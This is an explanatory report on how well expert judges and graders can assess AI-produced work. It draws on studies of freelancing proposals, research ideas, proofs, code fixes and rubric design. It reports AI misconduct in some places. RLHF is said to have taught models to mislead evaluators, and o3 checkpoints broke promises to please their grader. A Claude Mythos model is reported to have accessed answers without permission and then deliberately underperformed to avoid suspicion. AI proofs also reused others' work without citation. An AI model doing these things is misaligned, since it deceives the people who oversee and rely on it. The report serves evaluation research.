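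In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that wrote proposals automatically. Proposals written with it later averaged 11.9, a score that had previously been rare. In data from March 2024 onwards, the score no longer predicted five-star completion. The estimated effect of a three-point difference was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. Galdin and Silbert could only follow applicants who were hired, and a five-star rating is the client's opinion, but these limitations are unlikely to explain a change this large.

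The time an applicant spent on a proposal still predicted a five-star result nearly as well as before. Careful workers still did better work, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals. Among applicants who used the AI tool, those who spent longer on their proposals got lower scores for them. Proposal scores also varied more than before, so an employer who compared two proposals would still have found one clearly better tailored, but that difference would not have shown which applicant would do better work.

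The value employers placed on a one-standard-deviation improvement in the cue fell from $26 to $15, which is still too much for a cue that no longer predicts anything. Graders of AI deliverables may take longer to stop rewarding such a cue because, unlike these employers, they rarely see how the work turns out.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing the signal completely by modeling the market as it was before ChatGPT and removing the proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers relied on price instead, and the ablest workers tended to charge more. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about ability, which nobody can observe directly, so they are less trustworthy than the results about five-star ratings.

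ChatGPT can write a good proposal, but it can't give anybody a degree or ten years of good reviews. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) examined whether degrees and reviews also lost influence on Upwork, another freelancing site. Their data covered 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to early 2026. For each quarter, they built a statistical model that used freelancers' self-descriptions, credentials, reputation on the site, and prices to predict how many contracts each would win. They then compared work that AI can easily help with, such as translation, with work it can't, such as audio production.

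After ChatGPT's release, the combined importance of the first three fell by 7.8% in the most exposed work relative to unexposed work, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%. The importance of credentials fell by 2.4%, nearly as much as the 2.8% fall for self-descriptions. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that easier writing can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that clients expect AI to make everyone's work similar, and so see less reason to pay for an experienced person.

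The 7.8% needs careful interpretation because the four measures add up to predicted demand. Demand for the most exposed freelancers fell by about 7% over the same period, so the four measures together had to fall by roughly that much. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this, and point out that the informative part is how the decline was distributed, since price rose while everything else fell. They also had only the profiles from March 2026, not the ones clients saw when hiring in earlier years.

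Siddiq and Zhang's comparison of strong and weak profiles provides more direct evidence. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*, the hiring advantage of freelancers with strong profiles narrowed by 6.2% after ChatGPT's release and by 10.3% by early 2026. Cheaper freelancers in the most exposed fields won 7.9% more contracts by then. Siddiq and Zhang can't fully separate a change in clients' judgment from a change in the kinds of jobs they post. For example, clients may now do easy translations themselves with ChatGPT, which would leave harder ones on Upwork.

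On Freelancer.com, weak applicants became able to submit good-looking proposals without becoming better programmers. On Upwork, weaker freelancers may also be producing better work with AI's help, in which case it makes sense for clients to ignore their credentials. A blind test hides credentials and prices, so its judges have only the deliverable. Much like the Freelancer.com employers, they see a document that may be well made for reasons unrelated to the skill they want.

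### Training on approval

Polish can also come from training a model directly on people's approval, as AI developers do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. The developer uses their choices to train a second model to predict how much people will like an answer, then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. This makes models more helpful and pleasant to use, but it also rewards any feature that people approve of, whether or not the answer is correct.

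Suppose evaluators review ten valuations that all contain the inflation error. They notice it in three, reject those, and approve the other seven. A model could gain the same three approvals by learning to treat inflation correctly or by learning to put the discount rate in an appendix, where nobody looks. The developer can't tell from the approvals which change the model made, and training will tend to reinforce whichever one the model makes more easily. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive the evaluators, and without the model knowing anything about them.

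Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct, then compared their decisions with the true answers. Training on human feedback made the model no better at the tasks, but evaluators became more likely to accept its wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 points for programming problems. The models are now old and the evaluators had little time, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to GDPval's graders. The study does show that ordinary training can make errors harder to see, even with no instruction to mislead anyone.

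More recently, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of its training, before any safety training. Developers try to reward what they want, so a model that does what they want will usually behave identically to one that does whatever scores well. The researchers needed a situation in which the two would behave differently.

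Two copies of the same version of o3 each trained on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that followed its developers' wishes would break the promise more often after training on the second set, while one that followed the grader would do so more often after training on the first.

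The version from late in training tended to do what the documents implied the grader rewarded. It broke the promise 87% of the time when they implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a related set of coding tests, sensitivity to the grader's preferences grew during training, while sensitivity to differences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. This suggests that the grader had become especially important, rather than that the later version had simply absorbed the documents better.

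The graders were automated, and o3 had not yet had the safety training that a developer would normally add before release. The experiment measured broken promises and coding style, not whether the model would hand in a faulty valuation that looks good. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that optimizes for the grader's verdict could do this, because it will produce what looks correct over what is correct whenever a flawed grader can't tell the difference. That is a reasonable inference from their results, but they haven't yet demonstrated it with expert human judges.

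Højmark and colleagues do cite an incident that comes close. They report that Anthropic has documented a Claude Mythos model gaining access to a task's correct answers without permission and then submitting a deliberately worse solution. Its stated reason was that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The incident recalls the deliberate arithmetic mistakes in Turing's imitation game.

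## What happened when expert verdicts were checked against results

Researchers have sometimes checked AI work that experts had already judged against an experiment, an earlier publication or a formal proof. The experts were right in some cases and wrong in others, which gives some idea of when an expert's approval is reliable.

### Research ideas that somebody tried out

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University began by comparing human and AI research ideas in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers contributed ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced others. Seventy-nine researchers then reviewed the ideas without knowing where each came from. They judged the AI's ideas significantly more novel than the experts' and slightly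 less feasible.

The experts' verdicts suggested that the AI had the more original ideas, but a research idea is useful only if carrying it out leads to something. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore recruited 43 researchers to carry out human and AI ideas. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or the AI had proposed it. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea.

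They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code blind, and each project got four or five reviews. All scores in the table are out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
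|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas fell by one to two points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas did. The loss of the AI's lead is a solid result. The human ideas finished ahead, but with only 43 projects, that could be luck. Si and colleagues find significant leads for the human ideas on most measures when they count all 181 reviews separately, but reviews of the same paper aren't independent evidence.

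Effectiveness is the most factual of the four measures, because after the experiments reviewers could see whether a method beat simpler ones. On average, the first reviewers predicted the effectiveness of human ideas almost exactly but overestimated that of AI ideas by nearly two points. They weren't good at telling which particular ideas would succeed, since scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was negative, so proposals rated more exciting before the experiments tended to be rated less exciting afterward.

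Part of the reason is that the first reviewers had assumed success. One wrote that an AI idea was exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements, but the same could be said of many ideas. Once results were available, almost all the reviewers took them into account. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measures and high computing costs, which hardly anyone had mentioned when reviewing only the proposals.

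The AI also proposed impressive experiments that the researchers didn't run. One idea called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher assigned to the idea used an AI model as the rater instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made this kind of substitution in six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ones. These substitutions can't explain the whole fall, because the AI ideas' scores still dropped significantly more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

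Execution may have been slightly uneven. People with human ideas worked about 113 hours and people with AI ideas about 94, although reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and equally faithful to the plans. A third of the 66 people who signed up dropped out, nearly all for personal reasons according to Si and colleagues. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so a current system might do much better. The study is still good evidence about the reviewers, whose average expectations were about right for human proposals and much too high for AI proposals. That is what one would expect if an ambitious plan is a better sign of competence when it comes from a researcher who has run experiments.

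### Borrowed ideas that reviewers took for new ones

Novelty seems easier to judge from a proposal than effectiveness because the earlier literature already exists, but a reviewer still has to know or find the right paper. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si's code, four examples that Si's team had published, and ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist.

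The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant the document had taken a significant part of its method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Adding the cases in which these authors couldn't be reached raises the figure to 36%.

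Two of the four examples from Si's team were among the confirmed cases. One of them, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to estimate how sure a language model is of its answer. The expert reviewers in Si's blind test hadn't noticed that every part of the method had a counterpart, under a different name, in a 2023 paper. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" had become a "resonance graph".

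New vocabulary is an easy way to make work look original, and it also gets past software that searches for matching text. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, found none of the sources in the confirmed cases, and an academic search system called OpenScholar found one. The AI agent's own plagiarism check also missed the copying. In a separate test with deliberately plagiarised proposals, GPT-4o recognised the copying 89% of the time when given the source paper, but only 69% of the time when it had to find the paper first.

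People told to look for plagiarism may find too much of it. The researchers who wrote the source papers lowered four of the experts' scores by two points or more, and Gupta and Pruthi used the lowered scores. A bigger problem is that the experts saw only AI documents. Human researchers also reinvent old methods and forget to cite them, and without human proposals for comparison, nobody can say how many of those would have failed the same search. So the 24% is good evidence that a blind review for novelty can miss close copies, but not that AI plagiarises more than people do.

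### First Proof

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, but experts can take a long time to find out which. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine colleagues set AI systems ten questions in *First Proof*. The mathematicians had answered each question in their own research but had not published the answers. They posted the answers online in encrypted form and released the key about a week later.

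In the team's own trials, AI systems could produce a confident proof for every question, but only two of the proofs were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The magazine described most of the attempts other people sent in as "very convincing nonsense". Experts began to question several credible-looking proofs almost as soon as the official answers were out.

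OpenAI had run an unreleased model on all ten questions, with some help from mathematicians, and its chief scientist said that six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), posted six days after the proofs, OpenAI still thought so of five, but had changed its mind about question 2 after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. One retraction in six is a decent record for a week's work on specialist problems, but the capable mathematicians who had approved the wrong proof needed outside help to see the mistake, even though they had good reason to avoid an embarrassing one.

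The question-setters' comments on their own trials show how a wrong proof can look right. Question 2 asked whether one mathematical object would work for every member of an infinite family. Some AI answers used a different object for each member, which solves a much easier problem with a well-known solution. This is like showing that every lock has a key when asked whether a master key exists. Some of these answers included a note that the problem they solved was weaker, but others didn't.

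Question 8 was about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. The best AI proofs smoothed the surface near each corner and each edge, then joined the pieces. Mohammed Abouzaid, who had set the question, knew there must be a gap before he found it, because the proofs never showed that the choices at the corners were compatible with those at the edges. He read one proof carefully and traced the gap to a claim that the regions around the corners and the regions around the edges could be kept apart, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner.

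Shmuel Weinberger had a similar advantage with question 7. The AI proofs relied on only a couple of general properties, and he knew of a published example with those properties for which the conclusion was false, so every such proof had to fail. A reader without such an example would have had to check the argument line by line. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a "highly concealed, fatal error" in another attempt at question 7, by an AI system called Aletheia. An AI checker based on GPT-5.4 had difficulty precisely refuting the faulty step and was prone to object to a harmless assumption instead.

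Knowing the answer didn't make the question-setters hostile to AI. Tammy Kolda, who set question 10, said the best AI solution was better than hers because it needed less computation. She then searched for its main idea and found it in an existing paper that the AI hadn't cited.

### Referees with enough time

The second round, in June 2026, was closer to a formal test. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 39 solutions to ten new problems from four AI systems. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to referee them, with two or three on each solution. The referees knew that all the solutions came from AI but not which system had written each one. They were told to give most weight to correctness, and they couldn't rate a correct, comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however badly it was written.

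Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. One solution, in probability theory, took a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees. But the referees repeatedly noticed that AI proofs explained the routine steps thoroughly and gave little detail on the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. Thoroughness in the routine steps was a poor sign that a proof was correct, so the referees checked the difficult step itself. For one solution to problem 3, they constructed a counterexample to a lemma (an intermediate result) on which the whole proof depended, and found that the sources cited for the lemma didn't seem to include it.

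Problem 2 was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently proved. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. One followed it line by line in places, including the labels in his diagrams, without citing it. A referee, evidently Schwartz himself, called a similar omission "pretty shocking". Unlike the reviewers of the resonance graph, he was almost certain to recognise the source. The proofs were still correct, so anyone who only needed the theorem could use them.

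By October, the problem with the best systems was largely correct work that was poorly presented, rather than the polished but faulty work that people usually worry about. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), in which referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, reported that ProofCouncil, an academic program that coordinates several AI models, answered nine of the ten problems correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, answered seven. However, only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's had negative average scores for exposition. Judges asked which proof they preferred might well have chosen a clearer proof with a gap over some of these correct but poorly written ones.

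### Proofs that a computer checks

Nobody could keep up a ratio of 30 referees to 39 solutions for long. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In *On mass-produced math*, published four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted another 14 that had needed repairs and noted that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

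Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but the error rate could be higher, because a wrong proof that no specialist has read yet also stays up. Experts tend to overlook sign errors because the line containing the error looks almost the same as the correct one. The 6.8% discount rate in the €263 million valuation was likewise an ordinary-looking figure in the wrong place.

A better reason for confidence is that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author, human or machine, writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. Fluent prose and a famous co-author don't affect the check. The program rejects a wrong sign if the proof depends on it, and it rejects any proof with a missing step. A finished Lean proof therefore can't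 rely on unexplained "standard arguments", the fault that First Proof's referees complained of most.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the question the mathematician meant to ask. If somebody had translated First Proof's second question as "every lock has a key", Lean would have accepted a correct proof of that statement, and the question about the master key would have remained open. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. An expert still has to do this, but by reading a few lines of definitions instead of a long argument. Specialists also regularly check whether a statement means what they think it means.

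Some requirements are hard to translate into a form that a computer can check. First Proof's third question asked for a "nontrivial" random process with a particular long-run behaviour. The best AI answer used a standard method that takes the desired behaviour as an input and can produce almost any long-run behaviour. The process behaved as required, but Lauren Williams, who set the question, rejected it as trivial. A computer could have confirmed every step of the answer without detecting this flaw.

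Tests scored in Lean can also show how often a model fails, which announcements of solved problems usually don't. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and up to $300 of computing for each. A model scored only if it proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored on two problems (3%), and the other four models scored on none. Bloom had chosen the problems for their interest and difficulty, so settling even two is an achievement. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of around 9%. Such a test gives no credit for a proof that merely looks right, but it also gives none for a correct proof that the model can't translate into Lean.

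### Code that passed its tests

Programmers have long checked their work automatically with test suites, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. In this case, experts found faults that the tests had missed, even though a test suite is far more objective than an expert's impression.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a small study of this in August 2025, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the tests on 38% of them. When METR's researchers reviewed the code by hand, none of it was ready to use. Some of it lacked documentation or tests of its own, and some was badly organised. METR estimated that even the code that had passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes' work on average, about a third of the time an experienced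 developer would have spent on the whole task.

A larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark in which AI agents fix reported faults in open-source software and a test suite checks the result. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written fixes from three of the benchmark's projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests. Some rejections were over code quality, but others were because the fix broke something else or didn't properly solve the problem.

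Maintainers aren't a perfect standard either. METR also showed them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. The estimate that they would reject half of the passing AI fixes already adjusts for this strictness. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again, so many of the rejected fixes might have been accepted after brief feedback.

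Tests and maintainers can each catch failures that the other misses. A test suite is excellent at finding the failures its writers thought of, and a maintainer reading the code could easily miss some of those. But an AI agent can pass every test and still leave code that the next programmer can't safely change. The maintainers noticed this because they would have had to look after the code. In this report's terms, the tests were an incomplete criterion, so a model could meet it and still produce merely plausible work.

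### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tried the same approach on its own work in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). It gave AI systems tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. The systems had to find the relevant context and use the necessary tools. Epoch then marked the results against a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet.

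The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch's threshold for handing a task over to AI was 100%, and no model reached it on any task. If a staff member had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

One of the failures is a good example of merely plausible work. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on how much text each model could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

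A reader who saw only the write-up would have had little reason to object. AI models do fail to answer questions, 22% is a believable figure, and an unexpected weakness makes a report interesting. Someone who had run such experiments would be more likely to ask whether the models had reached the limit on answer length, and could find out by checking that limit and a few of the unfinished answers.

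The flaw in Hong and colleagues' other example was easier to spot, because seeing it didn't require checking a calculation. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one.

### Why GDPval looks so much better

These results seem to conflict with GDPval, in which GPT-5.5, an older model, won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals. Some of the difference arises because GDPval measures the share of comparisons won or tied, while Epoch measures the share of requirements met. A report that meets 65% of a client's requirements wins every comparison with one that meets 60%.

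A model that meets 65% of requirements on average may also complete few tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each of them 65% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten about 1% of the time. It would have to meet each one about 93% of the time to have an even chance of meeting them all. Real requirements aren't independent, and some matter more than others, but the calculation shows how a model could improve for a long time without completing any task to the employer's standard, and then start completing many of them.

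People can also fall short of an absolute standard. The specialists who judged MYCIN approved of only 55.5% of other specialists' prescriptions, and METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human fixes. An Epoch employee's first draft might not meet every requirement either. The missing 35% is therefore the gap between the AI's work and work that Epoch would publish, not the gap between the AI's work and a typical employee's.

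The choice of tasks also contributes to the gap between the two scores. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. This made sense for a test meant to find what AI can't yet do, but it means that "no task reached 100%" is partly true by design. GDPval's requests, by contrast, contain everything the model needs, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a style from examples.

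The remaining difference is who did the judging. GDPval's graders know the occupation, but they don't work for the client and will never use the spreadsheet. Epoch's staff know what a chart is for, which mistakes their experiments tend to produce, and who will complain if a number is wrong. They also have some reason to judge AI harshly when it is tested on their own jobs, and the evaluation wasn't designed to hide that the work came from AI. The difference in standards and the missing context are probably enough to explain most of the contrast. The pilot experiment suggests that knowing the job matters too, but two tests with different tasks can't show how much.

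### What the better judges had

The most useful comparisons are those in which different experts looked at the same work. Si's reviewers and Gupta and Pruthi's experts, all active researchers in the field, read the same proposal about the resonance graph. Si's reviewers had to rate its novelty, among other things, while Gupta and Pruthi's experts had to find where it came from. OpenAI's mathematicians reassessed the company's proof for question 2 after the official solution and commentary came out. They may also have known less about that branch of mathematics than the question-setter did, but they didn't have to become experts in it to change their minds.

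Seniority explains much less. The people who reviewed Si's finished projects had similar backgrounds to the proposal reviewers and spent less than an hour on each review, but they were harder to impress because they had the experimental results. The successful judges in the other cases also had something to compare the work with, such as an earlier paper, a proof of their own, the rest of the program or long experience of the same job. Most of the judges who were misled had only the work and a general idea of what good work looks like.

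Experts can reach the right verdict even with nothing to compare the work against. The journal editors who preferred AI peer reviews without reading the papers had mostly picked the more accurate kind of review. But they couldn't have known that, just as Si's first reviewers couldn't have known that the AI's most exciting proposals would disappoint.

These cases can't show how often experts are fooled. Researchers tend to recheck a verdict when it is surprising or when a lot depends on it, and a retracted proof gets more attention than one that several readers found correct. The models also differ greatly in ability, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra. Si's study is the least affected by selective checking, because its organisers tested ideas at random rather than in response to suspicion. In that study, the experts' preference for AI work disappeared completely.

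## How to design a test that merely plausible work would fail

Most of the judges who caught bad AI work had something to compare it with. The organisers of a blind test can give their judges something to compare the work with, and can also test beforehand how well the judges do without it.

### Testing the judges first

Before experts judge real entries, they can judge a practice set whose errors the organisers already know. For valuations, the organisers would take correct ones and plant an error, such as the inflation mismatch, in half of them. They would also vary the presentation so that both the correct and the flawed valuations include polished and plain ones. If every polished valuation were wrong and every plain one right, a judge who distrusted polish would get a perfect score.

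Counting the errors a judge catches isn't enough, because a judge who rejects everything catches them all. The organisers need two figures. The hit rate is the share of flawed valuations that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound valuations that the judge flags. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(10%) is about −1.28. If a judge flags flawed and sound work equally often, d′ is 0.

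Suppose Elena and David each judge 40 valuations, 20 of which contain a planted error.

| Judge | Flawed valuations flagged | Sound valuations flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.84 |
| David | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 1.53 |

Elena catches more errors, but David is better at telling flawed work from sound work. Given two valuations that differ only in a planted error, a judge with David's d′ would pick the sound one about 86% of the time, and a judge with Elena's about 72%.

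Despite his overall result, David may be poor at judging polished work. Suppose he caught nine of the ten errors in plain valuations but only three of the ten in polished ones, with one false alarm in each group. His d′ would be 2.56 for plain work and 0.76 for polished work, so his overall result would overstate how well he can judge an AI system that always writes well.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether 12 people with teaching experience could catch errors planted in an AI system's scores. The participants watched and rated 12 teaching videos, then saw the AI's scores for the same videos. The researchers had changed some of those scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters had been told to verify the scores and knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected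 to 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1.

Planted errors need screening. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their original 34 because experts didn't clearly agree or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. The organisers also need to include errors of omission. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. There were seven that no system found, and Litvak had created all seven by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. If a valuation omits the company's debts, the error could be similarly hard to catch because nothing on the page is wrong.

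Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble the errors in real papers, and the same doubt applies to any practice set. One solution is to collect errors that AI systems have made in valuations. Judges may also look harder in a practice round than in the test, so the organisers should plant a few errors in the test too.

The check is slow and not very precise. If each valuation takes an hour, 40 of them take a judge a full working week. Even then, David's 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true hit rate from about 39% to 78%. Organisers can use the results to drop judges who miss nearly everything, but not to rank the good ones.

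### Replacing impressions with specific checks

Structured job interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones, and a rubric adds similar structure to the grading of AI work. It lists requirements, and the grader decides whether the deliverable meets each one.

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark built this way. It has 200 professional tasks that depend on visual material, such as floor plans, circuit diagrams and X-rays. An expert spent three to eight hours on each task, collecting the files, producing a reference answer and writing a rubric with 71 criteria on average. Three other experts then graded AI deliverables for 50 of the tasks without knowing which model had made them. Any two of them agreed on 99.8% of verdicts, compared with 71% for GDPval's graders.

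The comparison makes rubrics look somewhat better than they are. The study covered only the more heavily weighted criteria, which were mostly factual, such as whether a computed value falls within a stated tolerance. GDPval's graders had to answer a harder question. More importantly, if the expert who wrote the model answer made a mistake, all three graders would agree on the wrong verdict.

The result therefore depends heavily on the criteria. The €263 million valuation would pass "states a discount rate and justifies it" but fail "the discount rate and the cash flows treat inflation in the same way", and graders would agree almost perfectly on either criterion.

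Even a good criterion can have little effect on the score when the rubric is long. MKA's criteria have weights from 1 to 5, and a deliverable's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. In an average rubric, one criterion with the top weight is worth less than 3% of the score. If the €263 million valuation failed two of these, one for the discount rate and one for the final price, and met all the others, it would score about 95%. Singh and colleagues considered reporting how often a deliverable met every criterion, but decided against it because one minor omission would then fail the whole task. A compromise is to label a few criteria as fatal, so that failing any of them fails the deliverable.

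The two ways of scoring can give very different results. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, graded AI answers to 615 questions from business school cases, including a discounted cash flow valuation of a luxury carmaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average, but all of them on only 49.6% of questions.

Patel and colleagues also point out that this kind of grading doesn't cover anything outside the checklist. An answer can meet every criterion and still contain a false statement that nobody anticipated. So after the checklist, graders should answer an open question, such as "Would anything else stop you from using this?" This brings back some subjectivity, but the organisers can record the answers separately.

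Experts also disagree about what a rubric should include. When three people with grading experience in business schools wrote their own rubrics for the same questions, they often gave the same answer different scores. This part of the study covered only ten answers, but it suggests that adopting a rubric shifts some of the disagreement in a preference test to the writing of the rubric. If two experts wrote rubrics independently and then compared them, they would see where they disagree.

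AI can grade cheaply once a rubric exists. MKA's automated grader, based on GPT-6 Luna, agreed with the experts on 96.2% of verdicts. Its mistakes were more often lenient than harsh, and it passed about one in fourteen of the criteria that most of the experts had marked as failed.

### Using known answers

If the organisers know the right answer, judges can check a deliverable against it instead of deciding how convincing it is. The proof assistant Lean goes further by checking every step of a proof, but for most professional work a correct final answer is the best criterion available.

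Microsoft's diagnosis study, published in *Science* in October 2026, is a good example. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version, describes its test of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system starts with very little information and must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. Each decision has a realistic cost. The final diagnosis either matches the known one or doesn't, however well the doctor or system explained it.

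Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, was right in 83% of these cases and in 80% of a separate set from emergency departments, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors were right in 22% of the complex cases without reference material, in 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and in 47% of the emergency cases, according to 박's Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor", 2026).

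Polished writing can't explain gaps this large, but the choice of doctors might explain some of them. 박 cites TechCrunch's objection that the doctors were internists and general practitioners, whereas a hospital would give such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The simulation also has to invent plausible results for any test that the patient's real doctors never ordered. The study scored diagnoses and didn't measure whether patients recovered. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

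Another weakness of published cases is that an AI system may have seen them in training. In the business cases, the models scored 85.9% on finance questions about real companies and 70.9% on those about fictional ones. Patel and colleagues suspect that the models already knew the real companies from public filings and the financial press.

For valuations, the organisers can avoid this by inventing companies. They specify next year's cash flow, its growth and the return investors want, and work out the price in advance. This tests whether someone can value a company from given forecasts, but not whether they can make good forecasts.

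### Questioning the author and using the work

Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos noticed that students at New York University's business school submitted good project analyses, but many couldn't explain a single decision in them when questioned in class. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), they describe examining 73 students orally with a voice AI system. It questioned each student about their own project and then about a case from the course. The exams averaged 22 minutes in the first group and 30 in the second. Three AI models graded each transcript separately, quoting passages to justify their marks, then read each other's assessments and revised their own.

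The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded the 36 exams in the first group. The instructor's marks were close to those of the most lenient model. After reading the passages the stricter models quoted, the instructor accepted most of their scores. Ipeirotis and Rizakos suggest that teachers easily give credit for what they know a student understood, even if the student didn't demonstrate it.

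This was an informal comparison, and the instructor might have been too easily persuaded by the quotations. The instructor had also been lenient partly because the course hadn't covered some topics well. The result shows that specific evidence can change an expert's overall verdict, but not that the stricter marks were right.

A 30-minute exam would cost an estimated $3.40 if the university had to pay for all the speaking time. In the first group, 31% of the AI examiner's questioning turns contained two or more separate questions, a problem the researchers reduced with a program that detected multiple questions. In the first few days, the examiner also gave six of seven students the same case, despite an instruction to choose at random. The researchers fixed this by choosing the case in code. Most students who answered a survey found the exam more stressful than a written one, which matters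 if human professionals have to sit it too.

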